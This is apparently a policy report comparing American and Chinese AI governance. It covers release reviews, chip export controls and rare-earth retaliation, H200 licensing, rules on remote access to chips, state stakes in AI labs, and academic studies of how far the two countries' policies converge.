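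The two countries' release requirements differ most on political content. In China, content control is the published purpose of the procedure. The US government has one rule on political content, which requires language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking and ideologically neutral". A company can ignore it by giving up federal sales. The Center for American Progress fears that US officials might also use their new power to secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

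Chinese developers can read more of the rules they must meet than American developers can, the reverse of the usual contrast between the two countries. A Chinese developer can read the filing requirements and the pass marks for the self-assessment, although it may get little explanation if officials keep asking for changes. An American developer can read the state laws, but the federal test is classified and the framework is secret. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which foreign companies have often complained about in China.

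American courts remain more independent than Chinese ones, but they offer a developer limited help because a lawsuit can take months, and a frontier model may be out of date by the time a judge rules. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by negotiating. Chinese law also allows companies to sue government agencies, but a developer that will need the CAC's acceptance for its next model has good reason not to. In both countries, it makes sense for a company to cooperate with the officials delaying its model. If that fails, an American company has more options, including appealing to state governments, Congress and a press that can publish its complaints.

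The US arrangement is also less secure than China's. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump cancelled the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Over about the next year and a half, federal policy moved from voluntary testing to something close to a licence, without a new statute. The next president could drop this arrangement as quickly, unless Congress has passed one of the bills by then.

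## How do the two governments shield their AI industries from each other?

The US government mostly restricts what Chinese AI companies can buy, while the Chinese government mostly restricts what American AI companies can sell in China. Since 2022 Washington has limited exports of the chips that train AI models. Beijing has kept American chips and models out of much of its market, and has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. By late 2026 Washington had agreed to allow sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China, but Beijing was refusing to let most of the chips in.

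Some of these measures are security controls, meant to deny a rival a dangerous capability even if domestic firms lose sales. Others are meant to protect domestic firms from competition, and several serve both purposes.

### From chip controls to rare earths

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits. The department tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply.

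China first retaliated by restricting trade in other products. In May 2023 the CAC barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American memory company, on security grounds. That summer China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, a day after the US Commerce Department extended its chip controls.

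Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage, because China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In September, the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by companies already on its lists. China responded in October with a rule under which a foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export a $1,000 component containing as little as $1 worth of certain Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would decide case by case on licence applications for uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential.

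Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and each government suspended its newest measure for a year. Commerce suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025 as part of the trade deal, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025).

### Selling Nvidia chips to China

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but that summer it agreed to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Members of both parties objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned against giving the government an incentive to license technology that would improve Chinese AI, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, complained in Fortune (2025) of "creative taxation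 schemes". The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the payments were open to challenge in court.

The deal brought in little money, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The CAC had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security weaknesses in the chip, which the company denied. That autumn, regulators told new data centres that had received any state funds to use only domestic AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) classes the order as "certainly harmful".

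The H200 is a more powerful chip than the H20. Trump announced in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The terms appeared in January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs export controls for Commerce, replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for sellers who meet certain conditions:

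- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or use manufacturing capacity needed for American buyers.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. If Nvidia has sold 1 million H200s in the United States, it can sell at most 500,000 to China.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment.

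The testing requirement also helps the government collect money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import them into the United States for testing before sending them to China. From the same day, a 25% tariff applied to certain advanced chips imported into the country but not intended for use there, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* by the law firm White & Case. An article in the National Law Review advised importers of H200s bound for China to allow for the duty. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least formally.

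Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then limited the imports. In July, Chinese officials told companies they could get permission to buy some H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

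By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

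### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one abroad. For example, a data-centre operator in Malaysia can buy Nvidia servers, and a lab in Beijing can train its models on them over the internet.

Chinese companies have also bought chips for their foreign subsidiaries. These purchases have required a US licence since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but for a year it was unclear whether the requirement still applied. The confusion began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but Commerce did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the older requirement still applied.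 By then hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms abroad, though this estimate, in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, comes from one unnamed industry source.

On 16 November 2026 Commerce released a rule that also covers renting, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A seller now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of computing power. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so a data centre would reach the limit with around 760 of them, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites, and the rule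 also applies if they take on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those countries if the seller reports the transaction. Commerce also repealed the Biden scheme's control on model weights, five months after using another export power to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

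The rule followed a dispute within the administration over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce acknowledged in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

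### Foreign models and takeovers

The US is much more open to Chinese models than China is to American ones. In early 2025 Texas, New York and other states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices because they feared the Chinese government could access the data. Private companies could still use Chinese models, and many did. China blocks ChatGPT and would require any foreign service offered to the public to meet the same content rules as a domestic one. When Apple wanted AI features for iPhones sold in China, it turned to Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic have also chosen not to sell in China, which further protects Chinese developers from competition at home.

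Both governments also control who may finance or buy AI companies. A US federal committee has screened foreign investments in American companies since 1975. Since January 2025 the Treasury has also barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

China restricts sales of its companies' technology to foreigners. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence. This gave it a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus's founders had moved it from China to Singapore, but it remained subject to Chinese regulators.

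### Competing for other countries

Both governments want the rest of the world to use their country's AI. Washington's main programme, from Trump's 2025 plan, promotes government-backed "full-stack" export packages. The November rule makes these packages harder to sell in some countries. A Brazilian or Indonesian company that wants American chips for its own data centre now has to wait for the Commerce Department's permission.

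China's main initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 1,000 a year, which is few for a programme aimed at the whole developing world. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

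China's diplomacy on AI governance may also help its exporters. Two months before the launch, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese companies will find it easier to sell their models in countries that adopt Chinese rules, and that American companies would face higher costs there, as well as political dilemmas where the rules reflect the Communist Party's preferences. That could happen over time, but the new organization's published aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", are too general to favour anyone's products.

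Indonesia and Brazil joined the Chinese organization in July, and in November Commerce added both to the countries that need licences for American chips. Commerce cited diversion as its reason, and there is no sign that their membership played a part. The timing still helps Chinese diplomats who want to portray the United States as an unreliable supplier.

### What the barriers have done in China

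Chinese chipmakers have gained a lot of ground on Nvidia in China. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose by roughly half that amount, from just over 300,000 to 572,000. These figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also shipped more than the year before.

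Shipment counts overstate the strength of Chinese chipmakers because a weak chip counts as much as a powerful one. Chinese chips had passed half of the domestic market by July, but Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Nvidia's H200, though not its newest product, has capabilities that no Chinese chip yet matches.

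Few H200s are entering China, but Chinese companies want them. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. These prices and orders, reported by AsiaOne, point to a shortage that Beijing's import limits have made worse.

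Beijing has a commercial reason to hold the H200s back. The stockpile in Hong Kong is larger than Huawei's total shipments for the first half of 2026. If officials let in all 600,000 at once, Huawei would lose customers just as it was catching up with Nvidia.

Each government has favored one part of its AI industry over another. American controls cost Nvidia sales, but they also limit the computing power available to the Chinese rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese import limits bring Huawei customers, but they leave Alibaba and DeepSeek with fewer and more expensive chips. Beijing's compromise of American chips for training and Chinese chips for inference reduces the burden on its labs in training, where the gap in quality matters most.

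It is hard to say how much of Huawei's growth each government caused. US controls cut Chinese customers off from Nvidia's best products and gave them a reason to try Huawei's, much as a Chinese import barrier would have. But Beijing's decision was the main limit on H200 sales in China in 2026.

### Why one measure can serve both purposes

One way to tell security from protectionism is to ask whether a government would still want the measure if it helped no domestic company. The 2022 chip controls pass this test fairly easily, since Washington imposed them even though they cost Nvidia and American makers of chip equipment a large market. China's order on state-funded data centres is harder to classify. Beijing has good reason to avoid depending on chips that Washington can cut off, but the order also guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers.

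The H200 rule of January 2026 serves both security and commercial purposes. Screening remote users makes it harder for military buyers to gain access to the chips, while the conditions on orders and manufacturing capacity put American customers first. The Bureau of Industry and Security also justifies those conditions on security grounds, arguing that China's computing capacity should not exceed America's. If leadership in AI is itself a security goal, almost any help for American companies can count as a security measure. The 25% tariff is harder to justify on security grounds because paying it does not make a chip less dangerous.

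The November rule's exemption for American companies also has two possible explanations. One is that Commerce can investigate and punish an American data-centre operator more easily than a Malaysian one, so it makes sense to trust the American operator with more chips. The other is that the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in Malaysia, who now need a licence for the same hardware.

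Both governments have bargained over their controls, which suggests that security is not their only concern. They suspended the Affiliates Rule and the October rare-earth rule together, and they have dealt with chips in trade negotiations and left them out of the AI talks agreed in September 2026. But rare earths go into weapons as well as consumer goods, so Washington may have been trading one security interest for another.

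### Is Washington copying Beijing?

Simmons's claim that Washington mirrors Beijing's protectionism fits only some of these measures. Most of the American measures have closer precedents in the United States than in China, and in one important case China copied an American method.

| Measure | Closest precedent | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls (2022) | Cold War limits on technology sales to communist countries | Older US practice |
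| US Affiliates Rule (2025) | The Treasury's 50% rule for sanctions | Older US practice |
| US payments for chip licences (2025) | No close precedent in either country | Improvisation |
| US export packages (2025) | US export credit since the 1930s, and Chinese state finance for Huawei's foreign sales | Partly imitation |
| Chinese rare-earth rule (October 2025) | US controls on foreign-made chips | Retaliation by an American method |
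| Chinese ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres (2025) | China's own chip policy since at least 2014 | Older Chinese practice, which US controls sped up |

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc and China through a committee that lasted until 1994. The 2022 controls revived that practice for AI chips. Miller & Chevalier trace the Affiliates Rule to a closer source, the Treasury's long-standing rule for companies owned by people under sanctions.

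The export packages are the best American example of imitation. Huawei sold mobile networks around the world with help from Chinese state banks, and many Americans regret having had no competitor to offer. Fortune reported that Nvidia, defending its chip sales in August 2025, told reporters that "America cannot repeat 5G and lose telecommunication leadership". Nvidia was arguing for its own exports, so its statement is weak evidence of what officials were thinking. Washington has also lent money to foreign buyers of American goods since it founded the Export-Import Bank in 1934.

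China's October 2025 rare-earth rule is a clearer case of copying. Washington had for years claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology. Beijing made a similar claim over foreign goods that contained small amounts of Chinese material. It did so less than two weeks after Washington's Affiliates Rule, so it was also retaliating.

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the American export controls of 2022, and the first phase of its Big Fund dates from 2014. The controls gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a practical reason to cooperate with that effort.

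The two governments have therefore become more alike in how they use export licences, mainly because China has learned to withhold goods that American companies need. But they still treat each other's AI products very differently. The United States mainly withholds chips and computing power from China, while China mainly keeps American chips and models out. This difference counts against convergence under the test for protection set out at the start. An American start-up can legally build its product on a Chinese open-weight model, but a Chinese start-up has no comparable access to Claude or GPT.

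## Do close comparisons find similarity or lasting difference?

Researchers who have compared large sets of American and Chinese AI documents find that the two governments share many aims and worries but differ more in their detailed rules. American and Chinese local governments resemble each other more than the national governments do. Almost all of this research uses documents from before 2026, so it is better evidence of where the two countries started than of what has happened in the past year. The main arguments that the differences will last are about who holds power in each country, and most of them are reasons to doubt convergence in institutions rather than in policy instruments.

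### What both countries worry about

Siddiqui, McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) made one of the most direct comparisons. To look for common ground for talks between the two governments, they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They included companies' own governance documents as well as government policy.

They coded each document by marking which topics it covered from a fixed list. The list was adapted from the scheme used by the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a large collection of AI laws and policies from around the world. Some of the topics were risks of AI, and the rest were ways of governing it. They then graded how far the two countries overlapped on each topic.

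Close comparisons have found strong or moderate overlap on several topics. Officials and companies in both countries worry about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. They also agree that many groups should have a say in governing AI, and that AI can itself improve safety. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also found concern about transparency and workers' rights in Chinese policy, alongside the better-known "core socialist values".

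The sample is uneven and partly out of date. If seven documents from each country mentioned a risk, that would be half of the American set but less than a quarter of the Chinese one. Much of the American evidence comes from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump had cancelled before the study appeared. ChinaFile reports that Beijing has given AI safety a higher priority since the Biden years, and Washington has gone from avoiding the phrase "AI safety" to holding back models. In any case, a single comparison can show how similar the two countries' approaches are, but not whether they are becoming more alike.

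Some of the overlap may also be common to most countries. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies and found that 71 supported AI research and 68 supported ethical use of AI. Two countries drawn at random from that list would both support research 92% of the time and both support ethical use 84% of the time, so we learn very little about the US and China from their agreement on goals this broad. Faveri and Bhasin found much less agreement on human rights and public participation. They use "divergence-within-convergence" to describe governments that adopt the same general language but act on it in different ways.

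### Older comparisons of strategies and rules

Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, compared sixteen American documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations with four Chinese national documents and a set of local plans. They used software to find each document's most important words, then read the documents to determine what kind of society each government wanted AI to create.

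The two countries' main similarity was that both wanted to lead the world in AI. American policy changed with each president, but all three administrations preferred to leave most of the work to the market. Chinese documents were more consistent. Seven prominent words recurred in at least three quarters of them, while no word recurred that widely in the American documents. This comparison probably overstates China's consistency, because a word can more easily recur in three out of four documents than in twelve out of sixteen.

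American officials wrote about China far more than Chinese officials wrote about America. The full report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 205 times. Only one of the four Chinese national documents mentions the United States. It does so eight times, usually together with the European Union or Japan.

Hine and Floridi also describe an episode that supports the idea of convergence through rivalry. In 2018 Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, wrote to Trump that the United States was not keeping pace with the plans of China and other countries, and urged him to create a national AI strategy. Trump signed his first executive order on AI in February 2019. Hine and Floridi acknowledge that this does not prove the memo caused the order. Still, a senior official used China's plan as a reason for an American one, which is better evidence of influence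 than a resemblance between policies.

Hine and Floridi's explanation for the countries' differences is less convincing. They trace American faith in markets to the Protestant work ethic, and Chinese faith in guidance from above to Confucianism. Such old traditions cannot easily explain changes as quick as Washington's in 2026, and Hine and Floridi acknowledge that the Chinese government does not simply embody Confucianism. They conclude that there is room for dialogue despite serious obstacles.

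Comparing rules instead of strategies reveals more differences. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares eleven sets of AI rules from seven jurisdictions, including the United States and China. It breaks down the five AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, into 74 specific requirements. Governments prioritized different principles. Those that chose the same principle often imposed different requirements, and even when they imposed the same requirement, the details differed.

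Training-data disclosure illustrates the last problem. California requires developers to publish a summary of the data, while China requires them to report their sources to the CAC. A coder could mark both as "training-data disclosure", even though the public can read only the California summary. A company could not comply with both rules by sending everyone the same document.

### Rich regions, poor regions

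Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred M. Wu and Minqiang Zhu compared regions as well as countries. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, where one of them works, they analysed 200 official documents issued between 2016 and July 2024. In each country, they chose two leading AI regions (California and Virginia in the US, Beijing and Guangdong in China) and two less developed ones (Montana and South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia). They read the documents for goals, strategies and the organisations involved, and used software to check which terms recurred and which appeared together, such as "government", "university" and "industry".

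The researchers found that, at the national level, the American government funded risky research, issued voluntary guidance and let companies and universities lead. The Chinese government issued directives, built research centres and testing zones, and steered companies towards projects that fitted its plan. Regional policies were more alike. California and Guangdong both cultivated ties between universities and technology companies and worried about attracting talent, while Montana and Qinghai both wrote cautious, general policies. The researchers conclude that wealth and technical capacity shape local AI policy more than the political system does.

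They give three reasons. Local leaders in both countries have room to adapt national policy, and some American states voluntarily use the federal AI Risk Management Framework. Regions with similar resources can carry out similar policies. Local governments also face many of the same problems, such as retraining workers and improving schools and clinics.

The last two reasons explain why California and Guangdong are alike but not why they would be growing more alike. If shared problems and similar wealth produce similar policies, the two regions should already have resembled each other in 2016. The choice of regions may also exaggerate the effect of wealth, because the researchers picked only regions at the extremes. They had an average of about twenty documents for each of the eight regions and two national governments.

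Combining documents from eight years can also hide a change of direction. The Carnegie Endowment describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation in China. The government later wrote many more rules, and its leaders gained new confidence after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A sample that ends in July 2024 misses that last change and everything Washington has done since Trump returned to office.

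The study is still good evidence that city and state officials in the two countries use similar instruments. Its finding about national governments is now less reliable because "voluntary guidance" no longer describes how the US federal government treats frontier models.

### Why similar documents can hide different practice

Governments may use the same word for different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied which words appear near "safety" in American policy documents from 2023 to 2025 and near *anquan* in Chinese ones. They counted which words appeared together within a moving 15-word window. Their score is 0 if two words appear together only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together.

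| Closest to "safety" in US documents | Score | Closest to *anquan* in Chinese documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.38 | Stability | 0.24 |
| Reliability | 0.34 | Evaluation or testing | 0.23 |
| Risk mitigation | 0.23 | Rights and interests | 0.23 |
| Auditor | 0.23 | Degree of threat | 0.21 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the two governments are regulating different things under the same name. American officials consider a system safe if it works reliably, while Chinese officials consider it safe if it does not disturb social order. If Guo and Zhang are right, negotiators could agree on a text about "AI safety" without agreeing on what the term means.

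The American half of this result is fragile because its strongest association seems to come from a single use of the word "robustness". A word that occurs once falls inside 15 successive windows, and in Guo and Zhang's counts "robustness" falls inside exactly 15. The Chinese half is firmer because "stability" falls inside 135 windows, the equivalent of about nine uses. China's filing procedure, which tests chatbots on political content, also supports the Chinese result. But both governments use "safety" to cover some technical failures, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that both worry about reliability, so the claim that they have no common object at all goes too far.

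Local officials may also write what their superiors want to read. Hine and Floridi compared Chinese local plans with a 2017 national action plan and found 418 passages that closely matched it. Many were headings or statements of ideology, but Shenzhen and Nansha copied a whole section on health-care research, and Guangzhou and Hubei copied one on industrial ecosystems. Some of these plans may have been mainly displays of loyalty. The regions' targets for the size of their AI industries added up to more than twice the national target of 150 billion yuan for 2020, while the core industry was worth an estimated 57 billion yuan in 2019. Hunan reached its own target a year early, but Heilongjiang, a poorer province, lacked the infrastructure and research capacity its plan assumed.

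Comparing only documents can also miss similarities. Trump's June 2026 order calls federal review voluntary, so a researcher who coded only its text would record a sharp contrast with China's compulsory filing and miss what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI that month. Document studies may therefore understate how far American practice has moved in 2026, as well as overstate agreement on broad aims.

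### Do state shareholders want the same thing?

Angela Zhang (2026) argues in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that government stakes in OpenAI and DeepSeek would serve different strategies, even though the talks about them looked like a clear case of convergence. American supporters of government stakes, from Trump to Bernie Sanders, mostly want ordinary citizens to share in the wealth that AI creates. Beijing wants to influence how the parts of its AI industry fit together.

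Zhang and S. Alex Yang of London Business School call the Chinese approach "platform state capitalism", in which the government runs its innovation system much as a technology company runs a digital platform. It attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with each other, and restricts their ability to leave. An investment in DeepSeek fits this strategy because DeepSeek's open models are popular around the world. If they run best on Chinese chips, developers have a reason to buy those chips and write software for them. DeepSeek has already worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips.

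The largest private companies in both countries invest in AI labs. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly in credits for its own cloud service, and Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have invested in American labs. Zhang argues that in China the state now invests this way too. An American government that held shares for the dividends would not have a plan for the industry, as China's does. It might also feel obliged to rescue OpenAI if it ran into financial trouble.

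Zhang wrote before the terms of the DeepSeek investment were known. The state fund ended up with a tiny stake, which gives it little influence over the company. DeepSeek was already adapting its models to Huawei's chips before the fund invested. Beijing may well want to coordinate the industry, but it probably relies more on chip import limits and subsidies than on this stake.

Intel is the best counterexample to Zhang's argument. The US government took a stake in the company to secure advanced chipmaking at home, which is an attempt to shape the supply chain through ownership. American policy towards AI companies also has features of a platform, since the government subsidises chip factories and restricts who abroad may use American models. Zhang's argument therefore refutes only the claim that government stakes in AI labs show the two countries' goals converging. It does not refute the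 claim that their policy instruments are converging, and for chip companies even the goals look fairly close.

### Frontier models or wide use?

Some analysts think the two countries want different things from AI. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University calls the American approach "model-centric" in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tsinghua University. Washington relies on a few companies to build more capable models, and expects technological leadership to let it set the world's standards. Lu describes China as building a "general-purpose infrastructure", in which the state links computing, data and industries so that AI spreads through the economy. Chinese strategy documents do not use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields.

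*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) makes a similar case, drawing on a talk by an unnamed Chinese expert. In this account, hundreds of smaller Chinese companies compete to sell products with immediate uses, especially robots, while American entrepreneurs pursue superintelligence. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner.

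If this is right, the two governments could use the same instruments for a long time and still build different industries. An American official would judge a subsidy by whether it produced a better model, and a Chinese official by whether it led more factories to use AI. The difference would also affect how each government thinks about slowing AI development. According to Rapley, Beijing does not see Washington's fears about what American models might do as a reason to hold back Chinese companies.

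But the contrast is less sharp than these descriptions suggest. Kulacki concedes that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI too. Beijing's partial exception for imported Nvidia chips covered model training, which suggests that officials care about frontier AI as well as industrial uses. The Trump administration's 2025 plan also promoted AI in particular industries. Lu rejects a simple division between a state-led China and a market-led United States, and sees both as trying to sustain long, risky research that markets alone would not support.

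Different aims are therefore evidence against full convergence of goals, and they make convergence of outcomes less likely. But they don't weaken the case for the state-market model, which describes only how governments and companies divide the work.

### What chatbots may say

Political censorship is the hardest difference to explain away. In addition to the political questions in the filing tests, Chinese regulators have run internet clean-up campaigns called Qinglang since 2016. The most influential words in Guo and Zhang's network of Chinese policy terms include "content" and "labelling", while those in the American network name areas where AI could do harm, such as education, employment and finance. The First Amendment would stop the US government from openly imposing anything like the Chinese rules.

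The US government's neutrality rule for the models it buys is too narrow to be equivalent to Chinese censorship. But Chinese AI rules no longer cover only political content, and officials in the two countries could eventually run the same tests for hacking or biological weapons, even if China also kept testing for political obedience. Censorship therefore rules out convergence on the overall purpose of release rules and on what users can ask a chatbot, but not on particular safety tests.

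### The Party's authority over companies

The Chinese Communist Party can ask a company for something without first finding a legal power to do so. Most large companies have Party cells, and Kulacki describes Chinese AI as controlled by an "astonishingly small group" of Party leaders. State ownership adds to this influence. Jernite and colleagues report that CXMT, a memory-chip maker and now mainland China's most valuable listed company, is roughly half state-owned, with the city of Hefei alone holding 36.8%. Two state telecoms operators, China Telecom and China Mobile, earned 21.7% of Chinese cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

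On this view, the Party permits markets in China and could withdraw them. Anthropic complained publicly when the US Commerce Department restricted its models, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek responding to the CAC that way. The Chinese government also exerts control across the whole industry through financing, permits and filing, whereas Washington's influence depends on its hold over a few large companies. If an American president lost interest in AI, most US developers would be left alone, while Chinese developers would still have to file their new models.

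Chinese companies still have considerable freedom in practice. DeepSeek's founder kept control of the company, most of the national AI champions had no state shareholder, and cities compete to offer developers money and light regulation. American companies were fairly obedient in 2026, as OpenAI was over GPT-5.6. The two countries can therefore share a pattern of state direction and private competition without sharing a source of authority. The Party's position rules out institutional convergence and makes Chinese businesses depend on official tolerance in a way that American ones so far do not.

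### States with laws of their own

Local governments in the US and China have been found to choose similar policy instruments, but they differ in their power to depart from national policy. Officials in California and Guangdong may both fund university research. California can also pass an AI law that the White House dislikes and go to court to defend it against the national government, while Guangdong can only adapt national policy.

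Federalism also makes it hard to place the United States on a single scale of state involvement. In 2025 the federal government was trying to reduce regulation while California was adding new duties for developers. A researcher who looked only at federal policy would have missed those duties and seen the country moving away from China on release rules. This is much less of a problem with China.

Beijing decided in 2014 to let government agencies share data about citizens and companies. DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* argues that the United States is imitating China's approach to centralised data, at a risk to privacy and democratic accountability. Federalism keeps American institutions from converging with China's and makes uniform American rules unlikely, but if the argument is right, individual policies can still converge.

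### Courts that can say no

American courts can strike down government actions, but Chinese courts will not overrule the Party. China's AI rules can still bind developers even though they don't bind the government. Chinese companies spend months on filings, and the rules affect how they build and test their products. Some foreign commentators dismiss the rules as meaningless because Xi Jinping and the Party can disregard them whenever they like. The Carnegie Endowment called this dismissal a blind spot in 2023.

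Independent American courts are too slow to help a developer with a model waiting for release, so in the short run they have not prevented the two countries from converging in practice.

US courts still influence what the government attempts, and the risk of losing a case may be one reason it labeled the June order voluntary. Unless Congress passes a law, one successful lawsuit could remove most of the US government's power to delay a model, while no Chinese court could do the same to China's filing system.

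## What would follow if both countries kept a state-market model?

Suppose that in ten years private companies still build and sell AI models, while both governments still influence the supply of chips, electricity and capital, and the release of models. Each government would have more power to slow AI down than it had in 2023, but also more reasons not to, because it would have money invested in the industry and a rival to stay ahead of.

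### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer gains when the developer's products sell. If it also decides whether those products are safe to release, the two roles can conflict. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake came while the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Trump has not taken up the offer. Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Trump ruled out nationalising the labs in an interview published on 1 October, but said "I might" about taking shares in them.

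An example with invented numbers shows how owning shares in an AI developer could change a government's decision. The developer wants to release a model next week, and the government could hold it back for three months of testing. There is a 4% chance that the tests would catch a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 billion of damage, so the delay saves $4 billion on average. Customers lose $3 billion by waiting, and the developer loses $20 billion of its market value because rivals win some of its business. A government with no shares can ignore the developer's loss, since the rivals gain the same amount, so it would choose the delay. A government that owns 10% of the developer would also lose $2 billion on its shares, which brings the losses it counts to $5 billion, more than the delay saves.

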